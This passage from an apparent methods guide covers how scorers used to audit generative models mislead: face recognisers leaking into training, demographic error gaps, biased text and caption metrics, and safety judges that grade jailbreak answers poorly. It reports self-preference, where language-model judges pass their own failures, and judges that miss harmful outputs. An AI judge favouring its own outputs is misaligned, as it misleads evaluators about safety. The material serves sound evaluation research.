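Cheng and colleagues designed the study and have an interest in this comparison. Every trial compared their method with a competitor, and the jawline measure suits a method built to change the shape of the face. InSwapper also generates faces at 128 pixels, half the width of MYSTIQUE's, and raters also found MYSTIQUE's results more realistic in 98% of the trials. Across the study, raters picked the same image for likeness and realism 87% of the time, so the 98% result for likeness probably overstates the difference in likeness.

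The result for GPT-Image is more convincing because it goes against the researchers' interest. Raters preferred GPT-Image's likenesses to MYSTIQUE's in 63% of trials, although GPT-Image's ArcFace score was much lower. Realism may have influenced their choices here too, since they found GPT-Image's pictures more realistic in 85% of trials. Even so, ArcFace ranks the three methods in the opposite order to what the raters' choices suggest.

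### Scoring against the photograph the generator received

Many generators take a photograph of a person and are supposed to draw that person in a new scene. If the evaluator then compares the output with the same photograph, a generator can score well by copying its pose, expression and lighting. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *WithAnyone*, call this the copy-paste problem. In their test set, two real photographs of the same person have an average similarity of only 0.521. Here are two of the generators they tested on pictures of one person:

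| Generator | Similarity to the photograph it received | Similarity to another photograph of the person | Copy-paste index |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstantID | 0.734 | 0.464 | 0.337 |
| WithAnyone (the researchers' own) | 0.578 | 0.460 | 0.144 |

InstantID has a large lead when outputs are scored against the photograph it received, and almost none when they are scored against the other one. The simplest remedy is to use a different photograph for scoring. *Meta-LoRA* (Topal, Budak and colleagues, 2025) does this by averaging the similarity over other real photographs of the person in different poses. But its photographs of each person share the same clothes and background, so a generator that copies these could still score higher if they affect the recogniser. Photographs taken on different days would make a stricter test.

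The copy-paste index measures the copying directly. It uses the angles between embeddings, where $g$ is the generated face, $r$ the photograph that the generator received and $t$ the other photograph:

$$M_\text{CP} = \frac{\theta_{gt} - \theta_{gr}}{\theta_{tr}}.$$

A value of 1 means the generated face matches the photograph the generator received, −1 means it matches the other photograph, and 0 means it is equally close to both. InstantID's average similarities correspond to angles of 62.4° to the other photograph and 42.8° to the one it received, and the two photographs are 58.6° apart. That gives (62.4 − 42.8)/58.6 = 0.33, close to the published average of 0.337.

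A generator that draws a stranger can also have an index near 0, because a stranger resembles neither photograph. Xu and colleagues therefore rank generators on the index only if their similarity to the other photograph is above 0.40. The similarity to the other photograph isn't enough by itself either, as three versions of *AnyPhoto*, tested on pictures of three or four people, show:

| Version | Photograph it received | Another photograph | Copy-paste index |
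|---|---|---|---|
| Before measures against copying | 0.836 | 0.494 | 0.518 |
| With altered and swapped training photographs | 0.278 | 0.215 | 0.071 |
| With the ArcFace loss added (final version) | 0.587 | 0.424 | 0.186 |

The first version scores best on both similarities, but it was pasting faces. When a prompt asked for a line drawing, it put a photographic face into the drawing. Only the index gives a reason to reject it. The remedies for copying don't remove metric leakage. Xu and colleagues trained WithAnyone with an ArcFace loss, so an ArcFace score could still be biased towards it, whichever photograph they compare its outputs with.

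When an audit tests whether a generator imitates people in its training data, copying a training photograph is part of the harm. An auditor who compares outputs only with other photographs of the same person could miss a near-copy, because it may be no closer to those photographs than the original is. The audit therefore needs to compare outputs with both the training photographs and other photographs of the same people.

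Similarity can also stay high when an output has lost the details that identify an individual. *FINER-PERSONALIZATION RANK* (Kilrain, Carlyn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a beagle with a distinctive spot on its head. Image generators drew a beagle without the spot, but the usual CLIP similarity was still high. The paper's method instead uses the generated image to search unused photographs, including look-alikes, and checks whether the right individual ranks first. In a test with real photographs of individual animals, CLIP gave an average similarity of 0.925 but a retrieval score of only 0.485, where 1 is perfect. A model trained to tell individual animals apart gave a lower similarity, 0.647, but a higher retrieval score, 0.803.

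### Language models that judge their own answers

Self-preference is a language model's tendency to grade its own answers more favourably than they deserve. Higher grades for its own answers than for other models' answers aren't enough to show self-preference, because the model's own answers may be better. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark with judges from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, each judge gave much higher raw grades to its own maker's models. Most of the difference reflected real quality, and the rest came mainly from the Google judge.

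Studies use different methods to separate a judge's bias toward its own answers from the quality of those answers, and the results depend on the method. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses other judges as the standard. Eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer closer to first than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures how much a judge differs from human labels, then subtracts the same difference for six unrelated judges. Most of the judges it tested favoured their own model or model family. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that only 8 of 20 judges favoured their own answers, while 9 marked them down and 3 showed almost no bias.

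Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a test. They counted how often a judge wrongly passed a failed criterion and calculated

$$R = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}.$$

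A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. These are the ratios for five of their twelve judges:

| Judge | Accuracy on code | Ratio on code | Ratio on instructions | Ratio on medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

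The most accurate judge of code had by far the highest ratio. When a strong model's code fails, it is often because the model misunderstood the problem, and it will probably misunderstand it again as a judge. Other models' failures include mistakes that it would never make and can easily spot. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains after they control for difficulty. Whatever the cause, the judge is least reliable on the failures that the evaluation needs to find.

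The results in the other columns are less certain. On instructions, only two of the twelve judges had a ratio significantly above 1. No program checks the medical criteria, so a majority vote of five judges served as the standard. On that benchmark, self-preference changed a model's score by up to 10 points.

Suppose the judge's own model and an unrelated chatbot each give 100 harmful answers in 1,000. The judge misses 20 of the harmful answers from its own model and 4 from the unrelated chatbot, a ratio of 5. The measured rates of harmful answers are then 8.0% and 9.6%, so the judge's own model appears safer even though the two are equally harmful.

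Hiding which model wrote a text is unlikely to stop a judge from favouring its own outputs. Pombal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues that linked self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes another explanation, from Wataoka and colleagues, who found that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. If that explains self-preference, judges would also favour outputs from closely related models.

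*A Shared Taste* re-examined an earlier study of whether models favour model-written text and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. It describes the effect in the wider literature as real but small, varied and mostly due to style. Some of the null results it cites are imprecise; for example, one study of four model families could not rule out effects of up to 13 points. Even the direction of the bias varies, so there is no standard correction, and an evaluator has to measure the bias for the particular judge and task.

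Overlap between the generator and the scorer matters more when the reported differences between models are small. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to child-safety risks. GPT-5.4 was one of the seven models graded and also one of the three judges. The models failed on between 2% and 58% of prompts. A 10-point bias could not explain that range, but it could easily reorder two models that are 5 points apart.

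### Why two scorers may count for little more than one

A second scorer is an obvious safeguard, but it helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. If each of two scorers misses a share $p$ of true cases, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, both miss

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If each scorer misses $p = 10\%$ of cases and the misses are independent, both miss 1% of cases. If the misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%, so the second scorer catches about a third of the first one's misses instead of nine-tenths.

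In the face-swapping results, AdaFace and ArcFace both scored InSwapper's faces above a real photograph. Their agreement is weak confirmation because both models learned to tell people apart with similar training objectives, and neither was trained to judge how alike two faces look to a person. FaceNet ranked InSwapper below the real photograph but still above MYSTIQUE. FaceNet isn't a fully independent check either, because its training data came from the same collection as the test photographs.

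Panels of language models can also be biased toward the generator's outputs. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference without removing it. *M-GATE* points out that comparing judges with one another can reveal only biases that differ between them. If all the judges favor phrasing typical of language models, they will agree, and the evaluator needs human labels to detect the error.

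Shared data can also connect the generator to the scorer. Xu and colleagues used ArcFace to identify people in the group photographs in their training set, accepting a match at a similarity of 0.4. If ArcFace mistakes one person for another, the generator may learn the same error, and scoring with ArcFace won't reveal it. The generator's training data may also include the test subjects. Xu and colleagues attribute the unusually high scores of OpenAI's GPT-4o on group pictures to its prior knowledge of people from television series. Such scores partly measure what the generator learned in training, although the test is supposed to measure how well it uses the photographs it is given.

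### Running the checks

The evaluator should first establish where the developer used the scorer in building the generator. It may have been used in the training loss or the inputs, but developers also use recognisers to filter training data and to choose between versions of a model. Choosing the best-scoring of several outputs has a similar effect, and repeated sampling also gives more chances of a false match. If the developer won't disclose how the scorer was used, the evaluator should assume that a popular one such as ArcFace or CLIP was used somewhere in development.

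The next step is to rescore the outputs with a model that was not used in development and was trained on different data, preferably for a different task. For faces, this could be a measure of face shape or a metric trained on human judgements of similarity, such as the one by Huang and colleagues. For voices, it could be a recogniser trained on speech in another language, as in Kato's study. For code or simple instructions, a program could test the answer instead.

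Counting the mistakes two scorers share on labelled cases tests how independent they are. If each misses 20 of 200 known likenesses, they would share about 2 misses if their mistakes were independent. Sharing 13 would mean the second scorer adds little.

For comparisons with real people, the evaluator should set aside photographs or recordings that the generator never received, then score both real samples and the generator's outputs against them in the same way. The real samples' score sets a ceiling that applies only to those references. For example, an average of 0.6 is below the real-photograph level in Cheng and colleagues' test (0.677) but above it in Xu and colleagues' (0.521). It also helps to repeat the analysis without people who may appear in the generator's training data. Cheng and colleagues found that 70 of their 240 targets closely resembled somebody in MYSTIQUE's training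 data. Leaving them out changed the ArcFace scores by less than 0.02 and didn't change the ranking.

Human judgements on a subset are the best protection against mistakes that all the scorers share. Raters in the MYSTIQUE study took a little over a minute per trial, so 200 judgements would take about four hours. The sample should include outputs the scorers disagree on and a random selection of those they agree on. Showing all images at the same resolution reduces the influence of picture quality, and asking about realism separately shows how much of that influence remains. In some trials, one of the two options should be a real photograph of the target that the raters haven't seen. If they often choose a generated face over it, they are probably judging something other than likeness.

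## Measuring error rates separately for each demographic group

A false match rate (FMR) is an average over the people in the calibration set. One demographic group's rate can be a hundred times another's, so an evaluator who knows only the average can misjudge how much a generator copies people in either group.

The gap arises because the same threshold applies to everyone, while the scores of strangers differ by group. A recogniser trained on few faces from a region may give those faces similar embeddings, so two strangers from that region tend to score higher than two strangers from elsewhere. In the earlier example of normally distributed scores, a threshold of 0.47 gave an FMR of 0.1%. A group whose mean non-mated score was 0.20 instead of 0.10 would have an FMR of 1.2% at that threshold.

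### NIST's measurements

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognisers that companies and universities submit. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from US police, visa, immigration and border records. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

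False match rates on good-quality photographs from immigration applications were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. But several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data matters. Rates were also higher for women than for men, and for children and the elderly than for middle-aged people.

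These gaps persist. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from June, reports that the FMR still depends on demographics for most of the algorithms that NIST receives. The slides give these figures for one algorithm from March 2023, at a single threshold with a nominal FMR of 0.003%:

| Group | FMR | Expected false matches in 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 | 0.6 |
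| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 | 50 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 | 139 |

Grother picked these groups to show the range, and other algorithms have different gaps. But all three rates are above the nominal rate, and the highest is more than 400 times the nominal rate.

Pairing strangers at random can hide such rates. When the same algorithm compared young Polish men with young Nigerian men, it made at most about one false match in a million. A random pool contains many easy pairs like these, which lower the average. NIST's results page, *FRTE Demographics*, therefore gives false match rates for pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. A likeness audit needs the same kind of pair, because a generated face that looks like an elderly Nigerian woman will mostly be confused with other elderly Nigerian women.

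### False matches that look like copying

Suppose the false match rate is 0.01% in group A and 1% in group B. For each group, an auditor compares 100 generated faces with 100 people in the training data, which makes 10,000 comparisons. Even if the generator copied nobody, the auditor should expect 1 match in group A and 100 in group B, so the generator would appear to copy people in group B 100 times as often.

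Subtracting an average baseline doesn't fix this. Suppose the generator really did copy 20 people in each group and the recogniser finds all of them. The average FMR is 0.505%, or 50.5 false matches per 10,000 comparisons:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Real copies | 20 | 20 |
| False matches | 1 | 100 |
| Matches reported | 21 | 120 |
| Excess over the average baseline | −29.5 | 69.5 |
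| Excess over the group's own baseline | 20 | 20 |

With the average baseline, the auditor would find no copying in group A and more than three times the true amount in group B. Subtracting each group's own baseline gives the right answer on average, but chance alone can change group B's count of 100 false matches by about 20 in either direction. Twenty real copies are hard to detect with that much noise, so a stricter threshold would help more than subtracting any baseline.

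The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that gaps like these look worse as ratios than they are in practice. In one NIST example, the FMR was 0.01% for white men, 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women. The rates for Black men and Black women are 2.5 and 10 times the rate for white men, but all three are small. This is a fair point about a single comparison, such as unlocking a phone, but false matches accumulate in an audit that compares each face with 1,000 people. By the earlier formula, the chance of at least one false match is 9.5% at an FMR of 0.01% and 63% at 0.1%.

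Grother gives a formula for the expected number of false matches when a search involves several groups:

$$N_\text{false} = p^{\mathsf T} F\, g.$$

Here $p$ lists the number of faces searched from each group, $g$ lists the number of people from each group in the database, and the matrix $F$ holds the FMR for every pairing of groups. In Grother's example, the database has 20,000 people from a group with an FMR of 1 in 100,000 and 80,000 from a group with an FMR of 1 in 10 million, and people from different groups never match. Searching for 1,000 faces from each group gives 1,000 × 20,000 / 100,000 = 200 false matches in the smaller group and 8 in the larger one. The smaller group makes up a fifth of the database but accounts for 96% of the false matches. For an audit, $p$ would count the generated faces and $g$ the people in the training data.

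### Missed matches that hide copying

A high FNMR instead makes the recogniser miss copies, which favours a developer who claims that the generator doesn't imitate people. Suppose the generator copies 100 people in each group, and the FNMR is 10% in group A and 30% in group B, about the largest gap that Grother and colleagues usually found. The recogniser finds 90 copies in group A and 70 in group B, so the developer reports 22% less copying in group B, although the generator copied the same number of people in both groups.

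Poor photographs cause many of these misses. NIST cites examples such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people, overexposed pictures of fair-skinned people, and cameras not adjusted for very tall or short people. In the 2019 tests, African American faces had some of the lowest FNMRs on police photographs, which were taken with a standard set-up. On lower-quality border photographs, FNMRs were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. An FNMR measured on studio portraits is therefore a poor guide to how often a recogniser will miss matches if the generator learned from badly lit snapshots.

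Age also affects error rates. In Grother's slides, a 2024 search algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the stored photograph was from their early teens and the new one was taken ten years later. An auditor who suspects that a generator copies school photographs should compare its outputs with photographs from people's school years.

Raising the threshold to reduce false matches in one group increases the misses in that group. An auditor who knows the group of each person in the training data could instead set a separate threshold for each group, so that all groups have the same FMR, and then report each group's FNMR. Grother and colleagues criticise academic studies for doing this, because most deployed systems use one threshold for everyone and the method hides the resulting differences in FMR. Their objection applies if the auditor claims that generated faces can't fool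 a deployed identity check, but not if the auditor is only using the recogniser to measure copying.

### What ISO/IEC 19795-10 requires

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 10* (2024) is the international standard for measuring differences between demographic groups. It requires a test plan that specifies the groups, the error rates of interest, the size of difference that matters, how testers will determine each person's group and how many people they need. Testers must report the experimental design, the intended application, the test population, the differences between groups, the policy for setting thresholds and where the test conditions depart from the intended use. The standard does not set an acceptable gap between groups and leaves that decision to regulators and buyers.

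It also advises against inferring a person's group from the face or voice sample. A distorting lens, for example, could change both the recogniser's score and the apparent group, which would create a false link between them. Sex has to come from self-report or DNA. No one can self-report a group for a generated face, but a likeness test compares the face with a real person, whose self-reported group the auditor can use.

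Testers often condense the group rates into one number, and the choice of number matters. Here are three summaries of the rates for the Polish, Kenyan and Nigerian groups above:

| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Worst rate divided by best rate | 222 |
| Worst rate divided by the geometric mean | 8.5 |
| Worst rate divided by the arithmetic mean | 2.2 |

The arithmetic mean makes the gap look small because the worst rate dominates the mean. ISO/IEC includes the geometric-mean version, which was also NIST's leading candidate in 2022, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. The article also describes a weakness of relative measures. A recogniser with FMRs of 0.0001% and 0.001% in two groups has a worst-to-best ratio of 10, while one with FMRs of 1% and 2% has a ratio of only 2, even though it is far less accurate for both groups. Evaluations should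 therefore report each group's rate alongside any summary measure.

### Voice recognisers and the choice of measure

One study of speaker recognition found that recognisers work worse for women, and another, using the same dataset, found that they work better. In 2024, Hutiri, Patel and colleagues showed in *As Biased as You Measure* how the choice of measure can produce such contradictions. They tested one recogniser on speakers grouped by sex and nationality. The first two columns of results below are relative to the average, so a value above 1 means the recogniser does worse than average for that group. The detection cost is a weighted combination of the two error rates at the best threshold. The last column uses a strict threshold that gives an average FMR of 0.1%.

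| Group | Equal error rate (EER) | Minimum detection cost | FMR at the strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian men | 0.88 | 1.57 | 0.5% |
| Indian women | 1.92 | 1.99 | 0.3% |
| Australian women | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.2% |
| German women | 2.91 | 1.66 | 0.1% |

Indian men have a lower EER than average but a higher detection cost, and they have the highest FMR at the strict threshold. The EER doesn't reflect this because it is calculated at a separate threshold for each group, and nobody would use those thresholds in an audit that needs an FMR of 0.1%.

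Hutiri and colleagues also compared two ways of summarising the FMRs at the strict threshold. One subtracts the largest difference between groups from 1:

$$1 - (\mathrm{FMR}_\text{max} - \mathrm{FMR}_\text{min}).$$

This gives about 0.99, where 1 means no bias. The other averages the relative differences over the $G$ groups:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left|\ln\frac{\mathrm{FMR}_g}{\mathrm{FMR}_\text{average}}\right|.$$

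This gives about 0.65, where 0 means no bias, and corresponds to a typical group differing from the average by a factor of 1.9. The subtraction can hardly detect bias here, because differences between very small rates are also very small. These differences still affect security. An impostor who tries once a minute would need an average of 1,000 attempts, or about 17 hours, to get past a voice lock with an FMR of 0.1%. An Indian man's voice lock has an FMR of 0.5%, so the impostor would need an average of 200 attempts, or 3 hours 20 minutes. The paper therefore recommends ratios. It gives no margins of error for the group rates, so the ranking of particular nationalities may change in a larger test.

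### Social bias in text and caption scores

Embedding scores can also depend on which group a text mentions. BERTScore measures how close a generated text is to a reference text by comparing the embeddings of their words. *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) tested it and four similar metrics on sentences that differ only in a pronoun. In one example, the reference describes a carpenter who makes a desk for a clerk because the clerk needs one. BERTScore gave 70 out of 100 to a version that calls the clerk "she" and 39 to one that calls the clerk "he", although the reference doesn't indicate the clerk's gender.

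Over 396 such pairs, the average gap was between 7 and 21 points for the five metrics based on language models, and below 1.3 points for metrics that count shared words. The averages ignore the direction of each gap, so a metric that reacted to pronouns at random would also appear biased. However, the word matches inside one of the metrics do suggest stereotyping, since it matched "she" with "nurse" in the reference but "he" only with "the".

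CLIPScore, which measures how well a caption fits an image, has a similar problem. In *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023) collected 92,049 photographs of men and women with various professions, activities and objects. They checked whether CLIPScore scored a caption with the correct gender, such as "a woman who is reading", higher than the same caption with the wrong gender. For 55% of the professions, activities and objects, CLIPScore was significantly more accurate for one gender than for the other. It was more accurate for women on "washing" and "necklace", and for men on "praying" and "miner".

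Metrics that count shared words showed no such gaps, but they compare each caption with a reference that states the correct gender, so they were unlikely to show any. The gaps in CLIPScore can carry over to a model trained on it. When Qiu and colleagues trained a captioning model to score well on CLIPScore, its gender errors rose from 6.3% to 6.8% on their photographs. On a standard test set, the rise from 1.4% to 1.6% was not statistically significant.

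These results matter for audits in which researchers prompt an image generator for pictures of people in various occupations and use CLIP to count the men and women. If CLIP associates miners with men, it may label some female miners as male, making the generator's pictures seem more stereotyped than they are. Cropping each picture to the face removes some of the cues to occupation.

### Classifiers that label race and gender

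Audits like these usually use a classifier trained to label faces, such as FairFace or DeepFace. Evidence about face recognisers doesn't apply to these classifiers. Grother and colleagues complain that people often cite studies of gender classifiers as evidence about face recognition, although the two work differently. ISO/IEC 19795-10 doesn't cover classifiers either, so an auditor has to look for separate validation on generated faces.

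Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested FairFace on both generated and real faces before using it to audit eight image generators in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of occupational stereotypes, one author checked DeepFace's gender labels on 50 of the 8,100 images.

| Validation | Source of the correct labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wei, Gulati and colleagues, generated faces | The prompts | FairFace: nearly perfect on gender, and it rarely confused Asian and White faces |
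| Wei, Gulati and colleagues, real photographs | Existing datasets | FairFace: 97% on gender, 90% on race but much lower for Latino and Indian faces, 73% on age |
| *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated images | One author's judgement | DeepFace: 96% on gender |

FairFace scores highest on images whose prompts named the group, such as "a photorealistic portrait of a young Asian female". Such prompts probably produce faces that clearly fit the category. An audit uses prompts that leave race and gender open, which may produce more ambiguous faces. The high scores therefore show that FairFace can label clear examples, but not that it can accurately label the faces in an audit.

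Researchers also leave out or merge the categories that are hardest to label. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) used FairFace to label people in generated pictures but counted only White, Black, Asian and Indian faces, partly to keep the labels reliable. Wei, Gulati and colleagues combined Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into "Others" after FairFace did poorly on real photographs of Latino and Indian people. A better classifier might not solve this, since the 19 human raters in their test identified White, Black and Asian faces with 89% to 97% accuracy but often confused the other groups with one another. Merging these groups makes the labels more reliable but hides some failures. For example, a generator that produces many Latino faces and no Indian ones could still have a normal share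 of "Others".

The 96% accuracy in *Newer Is Not Fairer* comes from 48 correct labels out of 50, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 99.5%. DeepFace's true error rate on these images could therefore be above 10%, but errors of that size can't explain the paper's main result, that DeepFace labelled 76.4% of faces as men. If the true share were 50%, DeepFace would have to label more than half of the women as men, even if it made no mistakes on the men. Smaller differences are less certain, and the paper marks 16 of its 80 combinations of occupation and generator as only indicative because they are close to an even split.

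An auditor can get more relevant error rates by having people label a sample of the audit's own images, as described earlier for concept detectors, and letting them answer "unclear". Correcting the group shares later would also require these rates.

### Running the test by group

For a likeness audit, the steps are:

1. Choose the groups before scoring anything, based on who is in the training data and whom the claim covers. Include combinations such as women over 65 from one region, because separate rates for women and for older people can miss a problem that affects only older women.
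2. Collect mated and non-mated pairs for every group. The two people in a non-mated pair should have the same sex, age group and region of origin. The photographs should be of the same quality as those in the audit, and some of the non-mated pairs should compare a generated face with a real person.
3. Apply the audit's threshold to each group, and record its FMR, its FNMR and the share of images that the recogniser can't process.
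4. If the worst group's FMR is too high for the number of people in the search, raise the threshold and measure both error rates again in every group.
5. Report the rates for all groups with their confidence intervals, and base the claim on the worst group for the error that would flatter it. For a claim of no imitation, that is the group with the highest FNMR.

The intervals matter because the worst of many groups can look bad by chance. Suppose 50 groups all have a true FMR of 0.01%, and the auditor makes 10,000 independent comparisons in each. The expected number of false matches is one per group, but there is a 62% chance that at least one group has four or more. About 18 groups will have none, so the ratio of the worst rate to the best can't be calculated. Merging groups gives steadier numbers but can average away the difference the test is supposed to find. If the auditor can't collect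 enough people from a group to measure its error rates, the claim should exclude that group.

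## Validating a language model used as a safety judge

Developers usually validate a judge model by running it on a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled, then reporting how often the judge agrees with them. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers of HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, tested a judge they had trained on 600 such answers. Researchers who only need a judge for their own experiment often do less. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compared its judge, GPT-5.2, with annotators on 100 randomly chosen responses, and they agreed on 97.

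Agreement of 97% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the answers were harmful. If only five were, the judge could miss three of them and still agree on 97. Many evaluators therefore report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the people used each label as often as they did but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose people label 10 of 100 answers harmful and the judge also flags 10, but only 4 of the judge's 10 are among those the people labeled harmful, so it misses the other 6. They agree on those 4 and on 84 safe answers, so the observed agreement is 88%. The expected agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, so kappa is 0.06/0.18, or 0.33.

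*MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of chatbots acting as counsellors, shows the same gap between the two measures. Its judge agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of responses, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Kappa also doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested two kinds of judge on 596 human-labelled answers. A classifier trained for the task found 97% of the harmful answers, though about one in six of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three general chat models used as judges found only between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. Judges like these could make a developer's chatbot look safer than it is, so the evaluator needs sensitivity and specificity as well as kappa.

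The share of a judge's alarms that are correct also depends on how common harmful answers are. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), one standard judge classified 85.5% of answers correctly in a set with relatively few harmful ones, yet more than a third of its alarms were false.

### An audit on answers to jailbreak attempts

A fixed validation set contains answers from particular generators to particular requests. A new generator may write differently, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a chatbot's refusals) can produce garbled or evasive text unlike anything in the set.

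*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four judges (Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench classifier) with human labels. The researchers gave 100 HarmBench requests to four open generators, both directly and with four published jailbreak methods. People then scored 6,642 of the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful.

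On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than guessing. Their accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the answers. When the requests were made directly, the HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 45% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. A different threshold wouldn't have helped much. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 (0.5 is chance), depending on the jailbreak method.

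Using several judges didn't solve the problem. For some requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. The researchers also measured how accurate a judge was on answers that the other three had all got wrong. Three of the judges tested this way were between 51% and 59% accurate overall, but between 17% and 30% accurate on those answers. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, the two accuracies would have been about the same.

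Papers that validate one judge with another call for caution, because both models could share a mistake. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) scored 15,822 responses with Claude Opus 4.7 and again with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two judges had a kappa of 0.79 and put the share of successful attacks at 53.6% and 50.0%. This agreement makes it unlikely that a quirk of one model produced the result. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) also used a second judge, but had a person label 185 responses as well, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Kappa between the judge and the person was 0.86 for unsafe answers, which is much better evidence that the verdicts are correct.

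### Labelling only the flagged answers

The near-chance results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* come from an unusual set of answers. People labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because most attempts end in an obvious refusal and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget.

Of the 6,642 answers StrongREJECT flagged, people judged 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper gives these as 78% and 22%, but it swaps the percentages, since 1,437 out of 6,642 is 22%. So nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags in this set were false positives, even though the labellers defined harm broadly. They counted partial compliance with caveats as harmful and didn't require the information to be correct or usable.

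The filter removes the easy refusals, which most judges probably get right, and also any harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed. Here is an invented example of what that does to a second judge's results:

| First judge's verdict | Answers | Harmful answers that the second judge flags | Harmless answers that it leaves unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 121 of 220 | 429 of 780 |
| Safe | 9,000 | 20 of 100 | 8,800 of 8,900 |

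The second judge has an accuracy of 55% on the first row alone and 94% on all 10,000 answers. Its sensitivity is 55% on the first row but 44% (141 out of 320) overall. An evaluator who labelled only the first row would greatly underestimate the judge's accuracy and somewhat overestimate how well it finds harm.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if only patients with a positive test get the definitive examination, the study overestimates the test's sensitivity and underestimates its specificity. For example, doctors usually recommend a prostate biopsy only to men whose blood test is above a threshold, so cancers in men below it go uncounted. Statisticians have methods to correct for this, but the simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found that they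 don't work well enough when there are few false negatives. A good safety judge should produce few false negatives, so labelling plenty of unflagged answers is better than relying on a correction.

The audit is therefore good evidence that false alarms can make jailbreaks look more successful than they are. Testers often sample many answers to one request and count a success if the judge flags any of them, so each extra answer adds another chance of a false alarm. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers allowed for false alarms. But the audit provides little evidence about how much harm judges miss.

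Two smaller studies also labelled unflagged answers, and in both the judge's errors were mostly false alarms. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) used a judge to detect whether generated text revealed a sensitive diagnosis. In a random sample of 300 texts, 19 of the judge's 51 positive verdicts were wrong, and it missed none of the 32 true cases. With so few true cases, its real sensitivity could still be as low as about 89%. Most of the false alarms came from texts that mentioned only symptoms, so the researchers reviewed all positive verdicts of this kind on generated text by hand and reversed 82% of them.

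*SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken requests, checked its safety judge against human labels for 500 answers and found 43 false alarms and 3 misses. In all 43 false alarms, the answer refused the request and then added harmless related content, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous, so the judge seems to have reacted to the topic.

If an evaluator can label only flagged items, the report should say so. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) does this well. It looked for wrong answer keys in cybersecurity tests by checking questions on which at least half the models chose the same "wrong" answer. The key was wrong for 23.8% of the questions checked, and the paper states that this is not an error rate for the tests as a whole.

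### Changes in style and wording

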